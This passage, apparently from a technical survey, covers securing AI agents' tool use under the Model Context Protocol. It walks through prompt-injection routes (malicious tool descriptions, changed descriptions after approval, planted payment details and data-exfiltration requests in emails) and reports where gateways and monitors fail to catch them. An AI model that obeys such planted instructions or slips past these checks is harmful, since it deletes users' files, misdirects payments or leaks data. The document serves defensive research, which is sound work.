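| Token passthrough | A server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it, and the receiving service assumes that someone has checked it | A server MUST NOT accept any token except those meant for it |
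| Server-side request forgery | A client fetches web addresses that a server supplied, and these may lead into a private network | Clients that run on a server MUST consider the risk and take suitable precautions, and SHOULD block private addresses |
| Session hijacking, now "state handle hijacking" | A server treats possession of an ID as proof of who is calling | Servers that use authorization MUST verify every request and MUST NOT accept the ID as proof |
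| Compromised local server | A user runs a stranger's program with all the rights of their own account | A client that offers one-click setup MUST show the exact command in full and get explicit approval before running it |
| Scope minimization | A user grants a token far more rights than the task needs, and whoever steals the token gets them all | Clients should start with low-risk rights and request more only when an operation needs them |

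The proxy in the first row is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Its consent page has to name the client, list the rights the client wants, and show where the tokens will go. Token passthrough can also make incidents harder to investigate, because the outside service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong program.

The fourth category has a new name because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, now issues an ID that the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. The model writes those arguments, so the ID passes through its context. This is another reason not to treat the ID as a password.

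The rules on scope minimization are guidance, with almost no firm requirements. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* for the November 2025 version of the protocol warns against wildcard rights such as "full access", and against relying on the rights listed in a token without further checks in the server. The token that the PocketOS agent found had wildcard rights.

The official guide's rules for servers protect users from careless developers and outside attackers, but a dishonest developer will ignore them. Where strangers run the server and may be dishonest, the guide already puts most of the protection on the host's side. The client has to be careful with addresses the server supplies, show the user what a local server will run, and reject sign-in links that aren't ordinary web addresses. The guide recommends running local servers in a sandbox but doesn't require it.

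### Descriptions reach the model before any call

A server's tool descriptions enter the model's context, so they can influence the model even if it never calls any of that server's tools. *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, a post from the security research firm Trail of Bits, calls this "line jumping" because the descriptions take effect before the approval step that is supposed to protect the user.

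Suppose the user has connected a trustworthy file server and a malicious weather server. The weather server has no access to files, but its description is in the model's context and can influence which drafts the model decides to delete. The file server then receives an ordinary request with a valid token. Even excellent checks on the file server may still allow the deletion if the user has permission to delete those files.

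Reviewing a server once before installing it isn't enough, because the server can change its tools' descriptions later. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". DZone relays a June 2026 analysis by Microsoft's security team in which an approved server does this, while each call still looks normal and nothing raises an alert.

### mcp-context-protector and what followed

In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a beta version of mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that sits between a host and a server and checks the server's text before the model receives it. It works as follows:

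1. When the user first connects a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and keeps their descriptions from the host.
2. The user reads the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate command-line program and decides whether to trust them.
3. The wrapper stores the approved text and compares it with what the server sends later.
4. If a tool is new, or its description or parameters have changed, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the server's instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.

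A person must then approve any new description before it reaches the model. Tool results need different treatment because they change with every call. The wrapper can pass them to software that looks for prompt injection and hold suspicious ones until the user releases them. It can also make hidden control characters visible, which can otherwise conceal text from a person reviewing it in a terminal.

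The comparison covers only text, so if a server's operator changed what the code does but left every description as it was, the wrapper would not block the change.

Trail of Bits acknowledges two other limits. Like any gateway, the wrapper doesn't receive the conversation. Users will also tire of reviewing a server that changes often and may miss something, so the firm recommends that security engineers review such servers centrally. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands, so this second limit is probably serious.

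mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a blog reply with the same title, praised the tool but doubted that developers would adopt it. They would have to set up servers through the wrapper instead of the stores that AI companies were creating. The reply also argued that chaining several gateways isn't practical, so developers would pick one that handles logging and caching as well as security.

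Later products fit that prediction. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) dates to April 2026, checks for changed descriptions as one feature of a much larger gateway. The wrapper is still available, though, according to Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*.

Other researchers want developers to sign their tool definitions, so a host can verify where a description came from and whether anyone has altered it. The Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) proposed this in 2025 using OAuth, and *AEGIS* (2026) cites a newer proposal for signed lists of tools. Trail of Bits thinks ETDI could be a more lasting solution if developers adopt it widely, but it requires changes to both hosts and servers, whereas a wrapper works with existing ones. A signature also proves only who wrote a description, so a dishonest developer can still sign a misleading one.

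### How the authorization rules tightened

MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its first version had no rules for checking who was calling a server. The maintainers have added to the rules in every version since. The table combines the histories in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

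| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework, so each developer decides what to do |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for, and servers must reject tokens meant for anyone else |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for clients to identify themselves, by publishing their details at a web address |
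| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server has answered them, when the answer identifies it |

These rules mainly protect servers from callers, but some also limit what a dishonest server can gain. Under the June 2025 rules, a weather server that receives the user's token can't use it to open the user's mailbox, as long as the mail server checks whom the token is for. The July 2026 rule protects clients that use several authorization servers. Before a client exchanges a sign-in code for a token, it must confirm that the code came from the service it contacted.

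According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 version also forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorization server, and it deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself. Older systems can still use that method, since the project's policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months before removing them.

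Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also describes a way for a server to request more rights during a task. Suppose the assistant's token only covers reading files. When the model calls `delete_files`, the server refuses and names the missing right. The client can then request a broader token from the authorization server, which may ask the user to agree. The model doesn't control this decision, but the approval is coarse because the new token can also cover later deletions.

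These rules apply only to servers whose developers choose to adopt them. Authorization is still "OPTIONAL" in the current specification, and developers of local servers that communicate directly with the host should not follow the rules under that specification. Leaving authorization optional can be reasonable for a server that offers public weather forecasts, which has little need to know who is asking, but the developer also decides whether to require it for a server that deletes files.

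A new version of the specification doesn't change servers that are already running. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that are no longer part of the specification.

### How many servers check their callers

Several teams have tried to measure this, with very different results.

| Study | Which servers | What an anonymous caller could do |
|---|---|---|
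| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers found through internet-wide search engines | Use tools without authentication on 40.6% |
| Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* | Servers that organizations had left reachable from the internet | List all the tools on about 70%, and get real data from a call on about 42% |
| Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | 76 reachable servers from two public registries | List the tools on 9% |

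The differences come partly from where the researchers looked. Sohail took servers from public registries, and most of them ran on Smithery, a hosting platform that requires sign-in by default. None of the 56 Smithery servers let anonymous callers list their tools, compared with 7 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Sohail's measurements date from June 2025, although the paper appeared in 2026. The cloud security company Wiz started from exposed servers, so its figures are weak evidence about servers in general. It also gives percentages without the number of servers they are based on.

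Zhou and colleagues provide the best available estimate for remote servers on the open internet. They confirmed that each server answered as an MCP server should, and found one false match in a sample of 100. Of the confirmed servers, 30.5% used OAuth and 29% used fixed keys or tokens. An open server isn't always dangerous, and most of the unprotected servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, left open by mistake.

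Servers that do check their callers often do it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws involving dynamic client registration appeared on 96.6% of the servers, which is one reason the maintainers' move away from it matters. The 119 weren't a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers that supported this kind of registration and let an outsider complete the sign-in process.

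Two studies conflict on how old these servers are. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers used the original 2024 version of MCP. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services in April 2026 and found 89.4% on the March 2025 version and only 8.3% on the original. Client and server negotiate which version to use, so the results may partly reflect the version each scanner requested. In both studies, though, very few servers used the newest rules.

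Some of these servers could do a lot of harm. Censys classified 687 services as offering control of a system, such as running commands, though it judged them by their tool names and didn't try the tools. Wiz, which did call some tools that read data, found servers that used a company's own credentials for anyone who connected. The database behind such a server can't distinguish a stranger's request from an employee's.

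Putting a rule in the server doesn't enforce it if the server relies on a model to apply it. In a few cases, the server's tool was itself an AI agent with command-line access, and the agent's judgment was the only check. One such agent refused a direct request for credentials but granted another request that had the same effect.

### The resource owner's own server

If users don't trust a tool server, the simplest solution is to use one from the company that already holds their data. A user who stores code on GitHub already relies on GitHub to protect it, so connecting GitHub's own MCP server adds no new party to trust. The company can also apply its existing permissions to each call, and it knows better than an outside developer which operations are irreversible.

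This doesn't protect users from the owner's mistakes, as Railway's original API showed. It also doesn't stop other servers in the same session from influencing the model. Many tools, including local programs that convert documents or edit files on the user's laptop, have no such owner.

### Microsoft's gateway specification

A company can instead put its own gateway in front of servers it doesn't fully trust. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) both favor handling identity, access rights and logs in a layer in front of every server. The NSA's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes gaps that need attention before anyone uses MCP in security-critical settings. These include weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited logs, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

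Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for its toolkit, describes such a layer in detail. The gateway handles each tool call in this order:

1. It refuses the call if the tool is on a list of banned tools.
2. If the company has made a list of permitted tools, it refuses any tool that isn't on it.
3. If the tool is on a list of sensitive tools, it sends the agent's ID, the tool's name and the arguments to an approval function that the company supplies. It refuses the call unless the answer is "approved". A pending answer blocks the call, and so does the lack of an approval function.
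4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
5. Otherwise, it passes the call to the server.

The gateway also scans tool results for planted instructions, leaked passwords and personal data, and blocks suspicious results by default. It rejects servers that use no authentication. It keeps fingerprints of each tool's description and argument schema to detect later changes. If one of its main checks malfunctions, it refuses the call.

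In the example of the three old drafts, a company would put `delete_files` on the sensitive list. The user would then see the approval question even if the file server's developer had written no approval code or was dishonest.

Some of the defaults are weaker than the stated principles. Under the specification, unknown agents start without access to tools, but if the list of permitted tools is left empty, the gateway allows every tool that isn't banned or sensitive. The first time the snapshot comparison runs on a server, it accepts the current tools as the trusted baseline and reports no change. The specification requires an automatic scan of new tools, but not the human review that mcp-context-protector requires.

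The specification is also inconsistent about changed descriptions. One component must treat any change as critical, while another classifies the same change as informational. The first is safer because a changed description can redirect the model. If the gateway can't reach its database of known software flaws, it logs the error and returns an empty list, which someone could easily mistake for a check that found no flaws.

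A company can correct most of this in its own settings. But the specification is a draft design, with no measurements of how many dishonest servers the gateway would catch or how much legitimate work it would block.

### What a gateway concentrates in one place

With a gateway, a company has to decide whether to trust one system instead of every tool server. It can examine a single gateway far more carefully than fifty servers from fifty developers, and a new rule applies to all the servers at once.

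A mistake also takes effect everywhere at once. If the gateway stores the credentials for each service, an attacker who takes it over can use all of them and switch off the approval rules. A gateway that connects to outside services under a single identity also falls under the guide's confused-deputy category, so it needs separate consent for each client.

The logs also concentrate sensitive data in one place. Microsoft requires an entry for every decision, including the arguments of the call, so the log will contain file names, customer details and whatever else agents send to tools. These records are very useful after an incident, but a company that keeps them has to protect them as carefully as the data itself. And because the gateway refuses calls when it fails, an outage can stop every agent's tools at the same time. Refusing calls is the right choice for deletions, but it is disruptive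 for everything else.

Remote servers are already somewhat concentrated in this way. Sohail found that 65 of the 76 reachable servers were on Cloudflare's network, so one failure there could cut off most of them.

Requiring sign-in protects a server from strangers, but Sohail notes that it also prevents outsiders from scanning the server's tool descriptions for planted instructions. In the sample, 83% of servers were closed to such scans. A gateway operator therefore needs credentials before it can check whether such a server is safe to use. Sohail proposes a public, signed log of tool descriptions that anyone could inspect without signing in.

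### Checks on both sides

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCP-DPT* that the best place for a defense depends on the threat. They divide MCP systems into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registries that distribute servers. For each attack, they name the earliest layer that can prevent it and another that can limit the damage if the first fails. They value the host because it can check the model's output just before it takes effect.

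The researchers also found that existing defenses mostly concentrate on tools, with gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain. This supports the case for host-side enforcement, but it doesn't measure risk, because they assigned attacks to layers by who has the authority and information to stop them, not by how often the attacks happen or succeed.

For the old drafts, the host and the server could sensibly divide the checks. The host or a gateway would confirm that the file server's descriptions hadn't changed and show the user the three paths. The server would confirm that the token was meant for it and that this user may delete those files. The user would then still see the paths if the server's developer forgot to ask for approval, and the server would still block unauthorized deletions if someone connected with a badly written host.

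The host and the gateway can check the request and the reply, but neither controls what a dishonest server does after it accepts the call, because the deletion happens inside the server's code. If that server runs under the user's account, it can delete other files and report that it deleted three. Only limiting what the server can access prevents this, for example by running it in a sandbox that contains only the drafts folder.

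## Whether a fixed check can cover every path and judge every case

Even an honest server with a well-written check may fail to protect the files. The agent may reach them by a route that bypasses the check, or it may make a call that the rules allow but the user wouldn't want. The first is mostly an engineering problem. The second is harder because someone has to write the rules before knowing what the agent will try to do.

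### Other routes to the same files

An approval rule in `delete_files` doesn't cover deletions that the coding assistant makes from a command line. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate for tool calls, but its guarantee doesn't cover any route that a developer leaves outside the gate. It lists the kinds of routes to look for: files, commands, network requests, code repositories, stored memory, and tasks handed to other agents.

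*CONTINUITY* (2026) demonstrates the problem in software that requires a signed permit for each protected action. As a control, the researchers modeled a second path that needed no permit, and the action went ahead even though every check on the normal path still worked. A developer who tests a check only by sending it bad calls would therefore miss this gap.

One reply is to close the other routes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway with three measures for this, from weakest to strongest:

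- A program scans the agent's settings and reports an error if the agent has built-in command-line, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files.
- Only the gateway holds credentials, and it adds them to a call after authorizing it. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to use.

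The third measure would help against stray tokens like the one at PocketOS, but only if the company first finds and removes them.

According to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), closing the network covers everything a confined program does over the network, but not its changes to local files or its exchanges with other programs on the same machine. That was enough for the actions the researchers measured, such as sending email and taking payments. It would not prevent changes to three drafts in a local folder, which also need limits from the operating system.

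*Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and monitors everything that passes between that machine and the working folder, the network or the user, so it doesn't need a list of the agent's tools. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent reach the monitor as the same kind of event, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

The other reply is to enforce the rule at the resource, as Railway now does by delaying the deletion of volumes. But there can be more than one way to reach a resource, and Railway's delay doesn't cover data deleted from inside a database.

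A company that runs its agents in the cloud, in something like Brooker's box, can therefore answer most of the coverage objection, but the objection remains strong for agents that run on a user's own laptop.

### When a permitted call is the wrong call

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues for enforcement but concedes that credentials "do not carry a worker's judgment" into an agent's work. An employee authorized to pay invoices will usually notice one that looks odd. A monitor applies only its rules, so Leong's monitor allowed 31 of 42 unwanted deletions that a valid token covered.

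Better rules can cover more cases. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested their software on 20 scenarios, some of which combined calls that were acceptable individually, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. With the full set of rules, the software classified all 20 correctly. It did substantially worse without the rules on combinations and on whether a tool's effects matched its task. Because the researchers also wrote the scenarios, the perfect score mostly shows that a check can handle cases its designers have thought of.

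### What Agenra's proofs cover

Some researchers prove mathematically that their monitors work. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is unusually precise about what such a proof does and doesn't establish. Agenra is a language for writing an agent's permissions. The core of its monitor is written in Lean, which lets a computer check proofs about the code.

| What the proofs establish | What they assume |
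|---|---|
| Every call that the monitor allows satisfies the installed rules and usage limits | Every relevant call goes through the monitor, and the surrounding Python code runs exactly the call that the monitor checked |
| A restricted argument came from the tool that the policy names | Developers have declared all of each tool's inputs, and the named tool does what it claims |
| Confidential data reaches an outside recipient only after an approved release step | Someone has labeled the data correctly, and the release step really removes the secrets |
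| An approved call runs at most once, exactly as approved | The person who approved it judged correctly |

None of the proofs shows that the policy matches what the user wants. In the main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice one email containing the public part of a private report. The original policy required the email's text to be public and the address to come from the company directory. It didn't require the text to come from the report, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text written by a stranger. When the researchers replayed calls from their trials with language models, this policy allowed five calls that a hand-written guard refused.

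Adding a rule that the text must come from the step that selects the report's public fields blocked all five calls and still allowed every legitimate way of delivering the report. But nothing required that step to start from the report. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a further rule that closes this gap. The proofs held throughout because the monitor correctly enforced each version of the policy.

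Changing a policy can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a policy permits one deletion of `draft-2.txt` and, listed after it, one deletion of `draft-1.txt`. To allow more, someone widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting `draft-1.txt` now uses up the widened permission and leaves none for a legitimate deletion of `draft-2.txt`. The agent could also delete `draft-1.txt` twice, once under each permission, which the original policy did not allow.

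Agenra can certify that a change won't break workflows that worked before. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that broke no workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But certification doesn't make a change safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two breaks no workflow, but it allows a second email.

### ToolFence: new permissions for each task

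If nobody can write one policy for every situation, software could write a narrow one for each task. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, do this in four steps:

1. A separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but none of the material the agent will read later. It writes the permissions for the task. The researchers call these capabilities, although they are records in the monitor and not tokens that the agent holds.
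2. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, and usually how many times the agent may use it. It also specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. A payee, for example, may have to match the request exactly or come from a file that the user named.
3. Before each call, fixed code looks for a matching capability, checks the arguments, and confirms that the agent hasn't used up its allowance.
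4. If no capability covers the call, another isolated model decides whether the task needs it. If that model approves, the monitor adds a narrow capability and the agent has to propose the call again.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and planted text causes it to try to pay $100 to Mallory instead. The tool and amount are the same, so a list of permitted tools would allow the payment. ToolFence refuses it because the capability names BillPay. It would also refuse a second payment to BillPay.

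Li and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded: no defense | Same, with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed: no defense | Same, with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: planted text | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: planted text and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
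| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The loss of useful work is small, but the fixed rules are only part of the reason. In tests on ASB with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers removed one part of ToolFence at a time. Without the argument checks, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the model that reviews missing permissions, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% with no defense. The fixed rules provided most of the security but refused too much on their own, so ToolFence needed a model's judgment to recover the lost work.

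ToolFence needed only 0.9 reviews per task to make that judgment, and it took 1.8 times as long as the undefended agent. Having a model review every call took 3.6 times as long and stopped slightly fewer attacks.

A separate test measured wrong decisions directly, using 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones. A check of only the tool's name accepted 89% of the unauthorized calls. The full set of checks accepted five, or 1.75%, and refused none of the legitimate ones. However, 226 of the 280 refusals came from the checks on timing and number of uses, and the researchers had added violations of those kinds to the test. The result shows that each check works, but not how common such violations are in practice.

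All five wrongly accepted calls came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A check on where a value came from can't detect this, because the value did come from the user.

Li and colleagues regard long tasks as the biggest remaining weakness. The reviewing model can extend the policy during the task, so an attacker can spread text over several records to make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work. The model may then grant too broad a permission.

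### Trident: a payment to the caterer

*Trident* (2026) never lets a model extend the policy in response to what the agent reads. Its main example is a request that nobody could fully plan in advance. The user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, with an invoice and a few requests. The user asks the agent to handle the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done.

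1. Before any task starts, an administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor the user can override. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file, including the caterer, Panera.
2. A policy model reads the user's request but not the email. It limits this task to one payment and to messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It also selects a payment template that the administrator wrote, for one payment of up to $5,000 to an account that must come from a vendor record. The account is still blank, so the agent can't pay anyone yet.
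3. The agent opens the email, but the planning model doesn't receive the text. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a form. From the form, the planning model learns that there is an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The amount stays sealed, which means that the planning model can pass it to a tool but can't read it.
4. The planning model looks up Panera in the vendor records. The monitor takes the account from that record and fills in the template, which now permits one payment to Panera.
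5. The planning model proposes the payment. The monitor confirms that the account came from the record, that the amount is no more than $5,000, and that the agent hasn't already used the permission. The payment goes through, and the permission is gone.

The email also contains two planted requests. One gives new bank details, and the other asks the agent to send the attendee list, including colleagues' dietary and access needs, to an outside address. If the planning model proposes acting on either request, the monitor blocks it without asking the user, because the bank details came from the email and the address isn't a contact on file.

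A second payment to Panera, for a small damage fee, would satisfy the root policy but exceed the limit for this task. Trident would then show the user the exact call, and the user could approve it once. The policy model isn't involved in this decision, so text in the email can't cause it to write a looser rule.

The amount is less well protected because no trusted record shows what the team owes Panera. A false invoice for $4,900 would pass, although the money would go to Panera. The user could reduce this risk by including a limit in the request, which the policy model can add to the template.

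Trident also limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit, and a choice among three vendors reveals log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The monitor counts these bits against a budget *β*, and counts messages about whether a step succeeded against a second budget *σ*. The researchers prove that, with everything else fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) courses of action.

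The formula is more reassuring for small budgets than for realistic ones. In tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of *β* and 5 to 10 bits of *σ*, depending on the model. A total budget of 24 bits already permits about 16.8 million courses of action. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high to have any effect, and credit the results to the sealed text, the policies and user review.

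Those tests used ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on material the agent has to read.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defense | Trident, if the user approves everything | Tasks completed under attack: no defense | Same, with Trident | Trident's approval requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% | 0.91 |
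| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 1.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% | 1.18 |

No attack succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that real users aren't that careful, so the figures for a user who approves everything are probably closer to what would happen in practice. Fewer than a tenth of Trident's requests showed an attacker's call, which makes one easy to miss.

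When there was no attack, Trident reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed from about 86% to 61%. Refusals explain little of this drop. The researchers read 48 failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 27, the planning model chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the reading model made a mistake or the planning model stopped early. Only one run failed because it needed text that Trident keeps sealed. Dividing the work among several models probably makes the tasks harder, and the drop might be smaller with stronger models. Trident also cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent.

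*Trident* acknowledges several remaining failures. When an email decides which actions to take, an attacker's request can look like one more item on the list, and only the user can reject it. The root policy may have gaps. Trident doesn't check whether a document is true, and it can't prevent a misleading summary, because writing one requires no tool call. It also doesn't limit what the agent's actions reveal. If the agent accepts a meeting invitation, for example, the sender learns that the user is free.

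### ConfGuard: checking a decision against a machine's condition

Trident would pay the invoice whether or not the caterer had delivered the food. For a few kinds of decision, software can compare what the agent proposes with measurements of the physical world. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, do this for agents that schedule machine maintenance:

1. A prediction model uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left, with a range of uncertainty.
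2. The first check compares the estimate with the machine's own history. Remaining life shouldn't rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle. If an estimate departs too far from this, ConfGuard sends the decision to a person.
3. The agent reads the manuals and writes a work order, which includes how urgent the job is.
4. The second check works out the urgency from the range. If even the upper end is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now. If even the lower end is above 60, it needs nothing. Anything else calls for an inspection.
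5. If the agent's answer differs, it gets one more attempt, and then the decision goes to a person.

In one example, the estimate is 70 cycles, with a range from 42 to 98. A planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance. The agent reports the 70 cycles truthfully, so checking that number alone would not reveal the problem. ConfGuard rejects the order because the range calls for an inspection instead.

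The researchers tested ConfGuard on simulated jet engine data with the model Qwen3-14B. When the rule was only in the model's prompt, planted text produced the attacker's chosen decision in 29% of cases. With ConfGuard, it did so in 0%. The researchers point out that this follows from the design, because the check rejects any urgency that differs from the calculated one. Tampered sensor data led to a harmful decision in 54% of cases with the prompt alone and 12% with ConfGuard.

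Used alone, the second check made the sensor attack worse, raising harmful decisions to 88%. The model had sometimes responded to the false readings by ordering an inspection, which was the right precaution, but the check rejected that answer and pushed the model toward the decision that would have been correct if the readings were true. A fixed check can therefore enforce the wrong decision when its data is wrong.

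A monitor built for comparison checks where data came from, as many agent defenses do. It left the 54% unchanged because the false number came from the proper source. But it stopped planted text from changing other fields, such as part numbers, an attack ConfGuard mostly missed. The two work well together because they detect different problems.

ConfGuard works when a formula can determine the right answer. In effect, the rule sets the urgency and the model handles the rest of the work order.

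Arunkumar and colleagues also report failures within ConfGuard's own area. An attacker could shift the history the first check relies on by changing the readings gradually, which caused false alarms for 64% of the readings from healthy engines. Another attack caused no wrong repairs but sent 96% of decisions to a person, which would make the agent nearly useless. The method needs records from at least 19 similar machines to keep unnecessary referrals below 5% on average.

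### What false refusals cost

In normal operation, ConfGuard sent 8% of decisions to a person. The researchers price each referral at $45, for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time, so referrals cost an average of $3.60 per decision. They put the cost of a missed engine failure at $50,000, so preventing one failure pays for about 1,100 unnecessary referrals.

The same review would cost more than an online shop's $40 refund, so the shop would do better to set a low limit and accept some mistaken refunds. The acceptable number of false refusals therefore depends on what the call could damage, and a single standard for all tools would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

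Stricter settings can also raise costs sharply while adding little protection. In one version of ConfGuard, raising the target for unnecessary referrals from 5% to 20% increased the cost per decision from $1.33 to $7.44. The share of healthy readings for which a patient attacker could cause a false alarm fell only from 87% to 78%.

More information about a tool doesn't always help. Ravindran and Deochake screened 16 tools, half of them malicious, and their rules judged 88% correctly using the tools' descriptions and observed behavior. Adding source code analysis revealed more dangerous behavior, but it also made the rules block more harmless tools with broad abilities.

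CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything. In the ReplanInject tests, no attack on it succeeded, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it wrongly denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. A company that saw such results would probably turn the protection off, as many Claude Code users did with its approval prompts.

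### A comparison that would settle the dispute

Readers can't rank these systems from their published results. ToolFence and Trident were both tested on AgentDojo, but with different models and attacks, and ConfGuard was tested on a separate problem. CaMeL's scores vary widely with such choices. Arunkumar and colleagues cite 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 42% and 46% in Trident's tests, 43% in ToolFence's with Qwen3-max, and 30% in SecureClaw's adapted version.

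Trident also deliberately excluded the latest models, because they resist the standard attacks so well that a defense has little left to prevent. That is a reasonable way to isolate what a defense adds, but the results don't show whether a company with a current model needs the defense.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested newer models, giving each the same tasks with no guard, with a simple hand-written guard, and with Agenra. Without a guard, an older Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. Either guard reduced this to zero, although the model completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in every condition. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 on GitHub tasks, none of 18 attacks succeeded even without a guard, so the guards had no measurable benefit. At medium effort, the model completed all 27 tasks in every condition, so the guards caused no measurable loss of work.

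A useful comparison would extend this design to ToolFence, Trident and an agent with written instructions alone. Each would use the same current models and tasks, and attackers would have the same time to adapt to each defense. Researchers would count both harmful actions and completed tasks, with and without attacks. They would also need real people to make the approval decisions, or at least to assume the same approval error rate for every system.

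The tasks should also include situations where agents could make honest mistakes, such as a folder that links to live files. If current models with written instructions caused no more harm than guarded ones, the case for complicated per-task policies would be much weaker. If the guards prevented harm that the models missed and blocked little useful work, the objection about judgment would matter much less in practice.

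Such a test would have to be large. Even if the 18 GitHub attacks were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 15%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 attacks with no successes.
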